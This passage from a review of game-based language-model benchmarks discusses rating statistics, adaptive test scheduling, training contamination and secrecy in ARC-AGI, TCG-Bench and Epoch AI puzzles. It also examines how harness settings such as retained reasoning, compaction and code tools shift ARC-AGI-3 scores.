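The data do not clearly separate second place from third, or fifth from sixth. In the full table of 39 models, they clearly separate only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs. For someone choosing a model, cost can matter more than such small gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol is about five points behind GPT-5.5 but costs a tenth as much per turn.

The top three models have not played poker, where GPT-6 Astra ranks first, and their positions could change once they do. The ranking is less sensitive to how the games are combined. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other methods, which changed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. The same four models stayed on top under five of the six methods, and under the other, GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-6 Astra in fourth place.

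### One strength for ten games

Predicting results from a single rating assumes that a model is equally strong in every game, which is plainly wrong for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 346 points above GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-ranked model overall, so its expected score against Luna is 88%. In Dots and Boxes, where Carbon ranks last, its expected score against Luna is only 37% based on their ratings for that game. A maintainer should therefore publish the ratings for each game next to the overall one, as Game Arena does.

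This assumption also makes the overall rating depend on the schedule. In another simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and added it back as if it were new. The three top-ranked models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, even though the simulated results followed their strength in each game. The simulated scheduler usually stopped lopsided matches after two episodes, while the live system had played about seven. A top model therefore played a larger share of its episodes against close opponents, which moved its rating toward the middle of the pool.

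This error is about as large as Carbon's lead over Argon. The order of the top three may still be right, since all three ratings fell by similar amounts. But comparing a new model's rating with that of a model tested under a different schedule could be misleading. Giving every new model the same minimum number of episodes against each opponent would reduce the problem.

### Caps, thresholds and a counting error

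Plomecka and colleagues say that the cubic rule and the targets are practical choices, not based on a formal power calculation. By such a calculation, 40 episodes are far too few to detect a gap of 40 Elo points from direct games alone, which takes about 590 episodes at the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. Results against shared opponents help, but many close pairs will still use nearly all of their episodes without a clear answer. A maintainer could save episodes by deciding in advance that gaps below, say, 30 points don't matter, and stopping when the gap is almost certainly smaller than that.

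Checking the results every few minutes also creates a risk of stopping after a lucky streak. In the simulations, though, the scheduler got the order wrong for only 0.13% of pairs with a confidence above 0.95.

The risk was higher in Game Arena's two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, because of a counting error. Each team has two players, both run by the same model. The scheduler compared every player on one team with every player on the other, so it counted each episode as four separate results, which roughly halved the standard error. For example, a lead of 1.2 standard errors gives a confidence of 0.88 and leaves the target at 20. The miscount makes that lead appear to be 2.4 standard errors, which raises the confidence to 0.992 and lowers the target to 8.

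In simulations of Word Association, correcting the error reduced the savings from 79.6% to 69.2% and the share of confident pairs in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. The error hardly affects the overall conclusion, because the eight games without teams saved 61.9% of their episodes. Even if both team games had needed every episode up to their caps, the suite would have saved 53.3% of its episodes and 61.0% of its cost. An automated test that compares the number of results with the number of finished episodes would catch this error before launch.

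### Choosing games as well as opponents

A scheduler could also choose which game to play next. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this problem. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The researchers judge the algorithm by its average ranking error over all rounds, which rewards finding a good ranking early.

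One study tested several algorithms for ranking agents on artificial data and on results from agents playing Atari video games. Elo ratings were consistently reliable, even with tasks and agents chosen at random. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method, looks for ratings that contradict as few of the observed pairwise results as possible. It did about as well as Elo on the artificial data and significantly better on the Atari results. When the tasks ranked the agents very differently, the error fell faster if the algorithm chose tasks that represented the different rankings in proportion.

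This suggests that the choice of game matters most in a varied suite like Game Arena. But Lanctot and colleagues count rounds rather than dollars, and one poker episode costs about as much as ten episodes of the other games, so a scheduler for language models would also have to account for cost.

### Choosing test questions for each model

A suite of puzzles or questions has no opponents to choose from, but it can choose which questions to ask. In Fluid Benchmarking, described by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, each model gets questions suited to its ability. The method uses item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. The chance that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly is

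P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the question as the opponent and its difficulty as the opponent's strength.

After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused question with the highest value of a² × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. For a model with ability 1, a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 has a value of 1.0. If the difficulty is 3 instead, the model has only a 1.8% chance of answering correctly and the value falls to 0.07. The program therefore avoids questions that are far too hard, just as Game Arena's scheduler cuts back on lopsided matches.

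Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks, using versions of six models saved at different points in training. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, the method's average error was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for randomly chosen questions scored by ordinary accuracy. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method is most useful when the number of questions is small. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, it gave more valid and more stable results than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many questions.

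Part of the gain comes from the scoring. Ten random questions scored with item response theory gave an average error of 14.1 places, about halfway between the other two results. A maintainer who has to give every model the same questions could still get this part of the gain.

The method also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys. Strong models tend to fail these questions as often as weak ones do, so the questions have low discrimination. Sets of 100 MMLU questions included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions when selected at random and 0.01 when selected by Fluid Benchmarking. The program can stop when its estimate is precise enough. For one model on one benchmark, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

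Unlike Game Arena's scheduler, Fluid Benchmarking needs a lot of earlier data. Hofmann and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the results of 102 other models. Questions that none of those models answered correctly all get about the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all of them will soon reach these questions, and the program can't rank them by difficulty. The maintainer then has to update the estimates with results from stronger models, which will happen often in a suite that tracks the best models.

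Another limitation is describing each model by a single ability, much like the single strength in Game Arena's leaderboard. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that a single ability can miss differences between skills. The survey also covers FAQ-PAI, a method that chooses questions partly at random and corrects the score for each question's chance of being chosen. Such corrections can become unstable if a few questions get very large weights, so the survey recommends recording every selection and stating how the final score is calculated.

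Newly generated instances also have unknown difficulty, because no model has tried them. A maintainer could instead estimate difficulty for each generator setting. With sliding puzzles, for example, the program could treat all puzzles with a 20-move solution as equally hard and choose a solution length rather than an individual puzzle. This works only if puzzles with the same solution length are about equally hard for models, which the maintainer can check by running several models on a few dozen puzzles of each length.

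## Keeping the test games out of training

Scores are hard to interpret if models have already practised on a suite's games. This practice can take three forms, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

### Leaked instances, lookalikes and known strategies

Nim, the game of taking counters from heaps, can leak into training in three ways. A model's training data may include the suite's own positions, such as heaps of 3, 4 and 5, and the model may have memorised the winning moves. Its developer may have generated a million other Nim positions, solved them with a short search program and trained the model on the solutions. Or the model may recognise the game and recall the strategy for perfect play, which is available online.

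Generating new heap sizes for Nim prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but a model that has trained on similar positions or learned the strategy can still do well. The designer has to change the rules to make a known strategy useless. In ordinary Nim, a player facing two heaps of one counter each will lose. Suppose a new rule forbids taking the same number of counters as the opponent just took, and a player who can't move loses. The same player now wins by taking one counter, because the opponent isn't allowed to take the other. A model relying on the usual strategy would misjudge such positions.

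| Defence | Against leaked instances | Against practice on lookalikes | Against known strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances from a generator | Strong | None | None |
| Private instances similar to the public ones | Strong until they leak | None | None |
| Private games that differ in kind from the public ones | Strong until they leak | Partial | Strong if the rules are new |
| Not revealing which game the suite uses | Partial | Partial | Weak, since the model may recognise it |

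Maintainers can also measure how much a model depends on familiar material. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) sorts chess positions by how much existing knowledge applies to them, from common positions that a model could solve from memory to completely new ones. If a model does much worse on unfamiliar positions than on familiar ones that an engine rates as equally hard, the model is probably relying on recall.

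### What happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks shows pairs of grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Official scores came from private puzzles, each with its own rule, so memorising the public puzzles should not have helped much.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could get around this. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a private one is likely to resemble one the model has trained on. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally".

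Published evidence that ARC-AGI data has entered model training comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the benchmark's grids as numbers from 0 to 9, which people see as colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but in its reasoning Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because even if the model had known which ten colours the benchmark uses, a random guess would match both numbers only 1 time in 90.

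The colour code shows that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not that it had trained on millions of similar puzzles. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and ARC Prize released some of them for training. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that OpenAI's o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set before it scored 75.7% on semi-private puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it raised scores.

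There is better evidence that the method is practical. The team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition relied heavily on generated puzzles and scored 24% on the private set with a model of only 4 billion parameters. However, it also trained the model further during the test, so the score doesn't show how much the generated puzzles contributed.

To test whether a model depends on the format, a maintainer could replace the ten numbers with unfamiliar symbols, which leaves most of the rules intact. A sharp fall in the model's score would suggest that it does. This test would not detect skill gained by practising similar rules. To detect that, the private puzzles need rules of a different kind.

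### How ARC-AGI-3 divides its games

ARC-AGI-3 takes this approach. Its 135 games form three sets:

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Showing what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Model providers, through their interfaces during tests | Official scores for leading models |
| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of trusted partners | The prize competition |

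ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games also use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public games. The foundation leaves public games out of its official scores and has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

This makes the public games less useful for development. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prize-winning competitor found that results on them did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard. This mismatch is partly intentional, but it leaves competitors unsure whether a low hidden score comes from a bug or from a method that doesn't generalise.

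ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores to look for leaks. Under its testing policy, a narrowing gap is a possible sign that the semi-private games have been exposed. This works if models normally score higher on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but in its current policy ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. In that case, a leak would widen the gap. The gap also closes without any leak when a model approaches 100% on both sets, as the best ones now do.

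The comparison is also imprecise. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across games, the gap between its averages on 25 and 55 games has a standard error of about 10 points, so only a large leak would stand out in one model's results.

### TCG-Bench: an open engine with hidden cards

A suite can also keep just part of a game private. For TCG-Bench, Alrashed and colleagues invented a trading card game in which two players start with 10 life points each and try to reduce the other's to zero. The engine that runs the turns and decides who has won is public, but the 30 cards used for the official scores are private. Other researchers can try the game and develop methods with a separate, public set of cards.

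For each legal move, the opponent simulates k random continuations to the end of the game, then picks the move that won most often. A larger k makes the opponent stronger without any new cards. Alrashed and colleagues tested 17 models and report about 50,000 games in total, although their description of the main experiment gives 42,750.

| Random continuations per move (k) | Models' average win rate |
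|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
| 2 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The adjustable opponent delays saturation but doesn't prevent contamination, because a model that has practised the game will compete evenly with an opponent set to a larger k.

If the private cards leak, the researchers plan to replace them and keep the engine, which takes much less work than designing a new game. They argue that this also keeps scores comparable over time, but their own results give reason to doubt that. Against the same opponent, with k at 2, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the open ones. A replacement set could differ just as much, so several older models would need to play with both the old and new cards before anyone compared new scores with old ones.

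To measure the effect of practice, Alrashed and colleagues also trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 transcripts of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. They report no results for a copy trained only on ordinary examples, and some of the gain may come from learning to write moves in the required format. Still, the result suggests a weakness in TCG-Bench's defence. Hiding the private cards doesn't prevent this kind of practice, because anyone can generate similar transcripts with the public engine and the open cards.

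### Hiding which game it is

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) goes further and conceals the game itself. The benchmark has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. A program generated the positions by playing random games and keeping mid-game states with one best move. Epoch AI does not publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts.

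Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses new chess positions from a published generator. Those positions can't appear in older training data, but anyone can use the generator to make thousands of practice puzzles. A secret counterpart conceals its game, which makes it harder for developers to prepare in this way.

The model has to see the position to choose a move, so the game is hidden only from developers. If the model recognises the game, it can still use strategy knowledge from its training data, though the altered rules may make some of that knowledge less useful. The secrecy is also fragile, because a model provider that keeps the prompts it receives could identify the game from a single one.

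### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check private test items for mistakes. The auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed *Chess Puzzles* in October 2026 and found that several configurations of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. It also found that Epoch AI had not publicly documented the differences between versions. Epoch AI fixed the main problems in a new version. An outside reviewer would need special access to find similar faults in *Mystery Game Puzzles*.

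Errors can be very common even in carefully made private tests. Only twelve of the 338 difficult mathematics problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath are public. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

One compromise is to let an auditor inspect a sample of the private games in confidence. If 11 of ARC-AGI-3's 110 private games were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. ARC Prize has an independent academic panel, but it reviews the foundation's methods and policies rather than every result.

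Testing a hosted model also reveals the test items to the company that hosts it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, a US college admissions test. People who take the SAT remember few of the questions, while a company that hosts a model receives every test item in full and could store it. Games are especially exposed because the company receives a long series of game states. ARC Prize has published 12 semi-private results for GPT-6 Astra, from six reasoning settings with two harnesses. If every run covered all 55 games, OpenAI's servers received 660 plays.

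ARC Prize requires providers not to retain any data from its tests, and it turns off web search so that a model can't send a puzzle to another site. It accepts that some data may still leak. These precautions can delay results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days.

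When a test is private, the public has to trust whoever holds it. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions and has access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 held-out questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. No other developer is known to have the same access, which makes it harder to compare OpenAI's scores with its competitors'. Five AI developers have donated to ARC Prize, though the foundation states that donations don't affect testing or scores.

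Whoever keeps the test private can also give a developer an advantage without revealing any questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company privately tested 27 variants of a model on a popular leaderboard before releasing one. If all 27 had been equally strong, the highest score would still have overstated their strength by about two standard errors on average. Limiting private runs, or publishing all their results, would reduce this advantage.

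Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private while publishing its design, including what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. A game suite could hide its levels but publish the engine, a few example levels and the results of human testing. Outsiders could then judge the method, but they would still need an auditor to check the hidden levels.

### Open games used for both training and testing

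Developers want to train models on many open games, but evaluators need games that the models haven't trained on. Even without deliberate training, public game files end up in training data. Alrashed and colleagues found Zork and other text adventures in C4, a large collection of web text, and traces of TextWorld's entire code repository in The Stack, a collection of source code.

With an open collection such as TextArena, a developer can train on the same games that an evaluator later uses. New random seeds don't solve this, because they change the positions but not the rules.

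The simplest solution is to reserve whole games for testing and release the rest for training. Close variants have to be in the same set. If Nim with three heaps is a training game, Nim with four heaps shouldn't be used to test unfamiliar rules. The maintainer could also ask developers which games they used in training and report scores on those games separately. This depends on honest disclosure, so the maintainer still needs some private games as a check.

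### Is practice on lookalikes cheating?

ARC Prize treats training on large numbers of games that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3 as overfitting, and tries to discount the resulting gains in its official scores. The benchmark is meant to measure how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game. A model that has played thousands of similar games has already done some of that learning, whereas the people who set the human baseline were new to the games.

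The case for letting developers train models on games similar to the test games is that practice can produce real ability. Schools teach mathematics through exercises that resemble the exam, and few people object if students can then solve other problems. ARC-AGI-3's human testers may also have had years of experience with video games. If a model trained on similar games does better on games with quite different rules, it has learned something useful, whatever the developer's motive.

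Claude Opus 5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether test games were kept out of training. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning, but Opus 5 was also developed after the games' format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

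Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar puzzles, but acknowledges that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result may be an isolated failure, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by much less.

The sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable either. ARC-AGI-3 squares action efficiency in its scoring, so a moderate improvement in play can look much larger there than on a suite with a different formula. Comparing both models' completed levels and action counts on the two suites would be fairer.

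Chollet objects to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings available to every user, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The same standard could apply to training, where it would allow a broad mixture of games but not copies of ARC-AGI-3's format. It is harder to enforce for training, because outsiders can inspect a published harness but rarely a model's training data.

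Whether training on similar games invalidates a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that needs a model to solve a particular kind of puzzle has no reason to object to training on that kind. To assess whether a model can learn unfamiliar games, evaluators should give more weight to results on private games from a different designer. They should also report these results separately, because averaging them with scores on familiar games would hide the difference.

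## Choosing the software that connects the model to the game

Even when the games are kept out of training, a score depends on both the model and the harness that connects it to the game. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 38% with another.

### Memory, tools and the view of the board

The history of a long game may not fit in the model's input. Each frame in ARC-AGI-3 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and each cell takes one token, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A level that takes 50 moves therefore produces about 205,000 tokens of frames alone. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026, the harness kept at most 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 frames, and discarded the oldest messages. By the end of a 50-move level, it had dropped the first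 moves, which often reveal the rules.

How much history to keep is one of five choices that the designer of a harness has to make:

| Choice | Plain option | Fuller option | What the fuller option can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning between moves | Discard it and keep the visible reply | Return it to the model with the next request | The model doesn't have to work out the game again |
| Long histories | Drop the oldest messages | Have the model summarise them (compaction) | Early discoveries survive |
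| Tools | None | Code, files, a search over past moves | The model can test a rule or find a route by program |
| View of the board | A grid of numbers | An image, a list of objects or only the changes | The model has less to decipher |
| Format of moves | Free text | A fixed format, checked against the legal moves | Fewer turns go to waste |

Some of these options also do part of the player's work. Suppose a move changes 30 cells and the harness sends only those, at six tokens each. The update takes 180 tokens instead of 4,096, which leaves room for much more history. But it also shows the model which cells changed, and a person playing the game has to notice that unaided. A designer who wants to test perception should send the whole frame, even though less history will fit.

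### From 0.5% in March to 30% in July

ARC Prize began with a very plain harness that gave the model no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the system prompt in full. It tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%.

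ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation investigated why later models still failed. The foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This is a good way to find where a model goes wrong, but it is less good at finding the cause, because a model that misunderstands a rule and a model that has lost its earlier notes on that rule can write much the same thing.

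Claude Opus 4.8 then reached about 1.5% for roughly $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize changed the system prompt at the same time because it had noticed that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models. The March scores and the later ones are both official, but they therefore come from slightly different tests.

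The first large gains came in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers read the recorded games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

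OpenAI rebuilt the harness with two settings that it uses in its own products. One returns the model's earlier reasoning to it with each request. The other replaces truncation with compaction, so the model continues from a summary when the history grows too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It needed less reasoning before each move because it still had access to its earlier conclusions. OpenAI estimates from recordings of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the same games.

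Because of the squared scoring, a model that completes the same levels with 1.7 times fewer actions nearly triples its score, so a tripled score doesn't mean that the model solved three times as many levels. OpenAI published results only with both settings off and with both on. Two more runs, each with only one setting on, would have shown how much each setting contributes.

The 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2% don't establish which model was ahead, although news coverage compared them and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model had beaten Anthropic's. The 38.3% is a score on the public games with OpenAI's harness, while the 30.2% is a score on the semi-private games with the official one. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's harness, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22%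 on the semi-private ones, which is below Opus 5's score. This conversion is rough because the ratio varies between models, and Opus 4.8's public score was 3.5 times its semi-private one.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize had decided to test GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness by the time the model came out in early September. The Standard harness keeps the minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. All the scores below are for the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

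| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Difference in points | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
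| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The usual summary of Astra's results, 62.7% in the Standard harness against 99.9% with the provider's features, compares scores from two different effort levels. When effort is held constant, the harness accounts for 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort and more than 80 at low effort. The gap changes because Astra's score depended heavily on effort level in the Standard harness but stayed almost the same with the provider's features.

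The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. In the 167 cases across the public and semi-private sets where a game was solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, it was about 3.7 times as fast. More reasoning also lowered its cost, from $23,457 with none to $17,332 at maximum, probably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves, and each move is a paid request.

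In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Chance may explain some of this, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Another possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off writes its reasoning in the visible reply, the only part the Standard harness keeps. If so, using the same harness for every model can still favour those that reason in their visible replies. A maintainer could check this by prompting the model, at low reasoning, to end every reply with its conclusions about the rules.

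The Standard harness makes the logs more informative because readers can see everything the model carries forward. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact notation. In one game it recorded a plan as a list of mechanisms to extend or retract by set amounts, and in another it logged the turn, the player's position and the direction the player was facing. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders can see that the model understood a game but not how.

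### The case for a plain common harness

ARC Prize tests how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. Its human testers had no briefing, strategies or tools, and it tries to give models the same conditions. A harness written for the benchmark contains its author's ideas about how to play, so a high score partly measures those ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future general intelligence would not need this kind of help with each new task.

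The foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

The TR87 result shows that the model could read the frames and send its moves correctly, so the interface was not what held it back. ARC Prize also concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. The two examples only partly support this, because the Duke harness did carry over to TR87, which is not one of the three games the researchers worked from. They do show that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, so its average benefit depends on which games are in the suite.

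A common harness also gives every model the same prompt and memory, so a difference between two scores can't come from one company having built a better harness.

### The case for the settings used in products

OpenAI replies that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to reason privately and to build on that reasoning over a long conversation, and it runs them this way in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. A test that deletes the reasoning measures the model under conditions that few customers will encounter. OpenAI says a generic harness that dropped reasoning had caused a low public score before.

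The comparison with people also supports this view. Human testers remember why they made their last move, and erasing that memory after every turn would seem unfair. They had neither the need nor the means to take notes, which weakens the reply ARC Prize could make, that the model can write down anything it will need later.

OpenAI's argument is weaker when the purpose is to compare companies. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with its settings, but these are features of its own interface, and other providers offer different ones. According to The Decoder, François Chollet of ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by acknowledging "a potential parity issue", but he considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Part of the dispute was whether the official test had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface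 already had.

*ARC-AGI-3* predicted that providers would build good ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems, as happened when step-by-step prompting developed into reasoning models such as o1. Retained reasoning and compaction fit this prediction. They also meet Chollet's standard for harnesses because they are general settings open to every user.

The choice of harness should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. The provider's settings are more informative for someone choosing a model for long tasks, because the model will have those features when it is used. Studying how well models manage with a bare interface requires the plain harness, and the scores from the two setups are not interchangeable.

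### Scores up to December 2026

Several models approached the maximum score in the autumn, after Astra. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November, but its list gives one score per release without naming the harness. The foundation promises in its testing policy to label every result clearly. The news site Paktechstan names some harnesses in its report on ARC Prize's results of 4 December. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness.

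| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter | Listed without a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | | 99.1% |
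| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | |

The ranking of the models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score with the Provider Adapter. Both models' Standard scores come from single runs, so part of the 11-point gap may be luck.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This is true of the Provider Adapter results, where GPT-6 Astra and its successor are 0.1 points apart, too close to distinguish. With the Standard harness, they are 7.6 points apart and both have room to improve. Removing help from the harness has thus kept the same games informative for longer. However, the remaining differences may depend less on learning a new game than on taking good notes, and a maintainer who keeps a suite useful this way should say that the ability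 being tested has changed.

Smaller models still score poorly on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, so the suite remains useful for comparing smaller models, whichever harness produced those scores.

### What code tools add

ARC Prize leaves tools off by default and declares any exception. It also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. Astra built a set of programs for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

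Older models improved just as much with code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness from July 2026. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against the moves so far and uses it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's.

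For the Schema figure, any game that scored below 80% got another run at a higher effort level, and the better score counted. This can raise the average a lot: a model that solves each game half the time would average 50% on one run but 75% on the better of two. A suite that allows reruns should publish the first-run score too.

Code tools also featured in the ARC Prize competition, where entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tries out a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain when its context fills up. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

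Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to the Paktechstan report. The competition uses fully private games and its own hardware limits, so this score isn't comparable with hosted models' semi-private results, and isn't directly comparable with Frieder's. Nobody won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers for the first eligible agent to score 100%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers. Their method stores everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code, so it doesn't have to truncate or summarise the history.

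More complex software doesn't always help. In an earlier round of the competition, the third-placed entry, "forge", could generate several candidate moves, score them and prefer reversible ones when the model was unsure. ARC Prize reports that forge's best run had all of these features switched off and kept only a picture of the board, a memory of past reflections and a check for legal moves.

### Switching modules on and off

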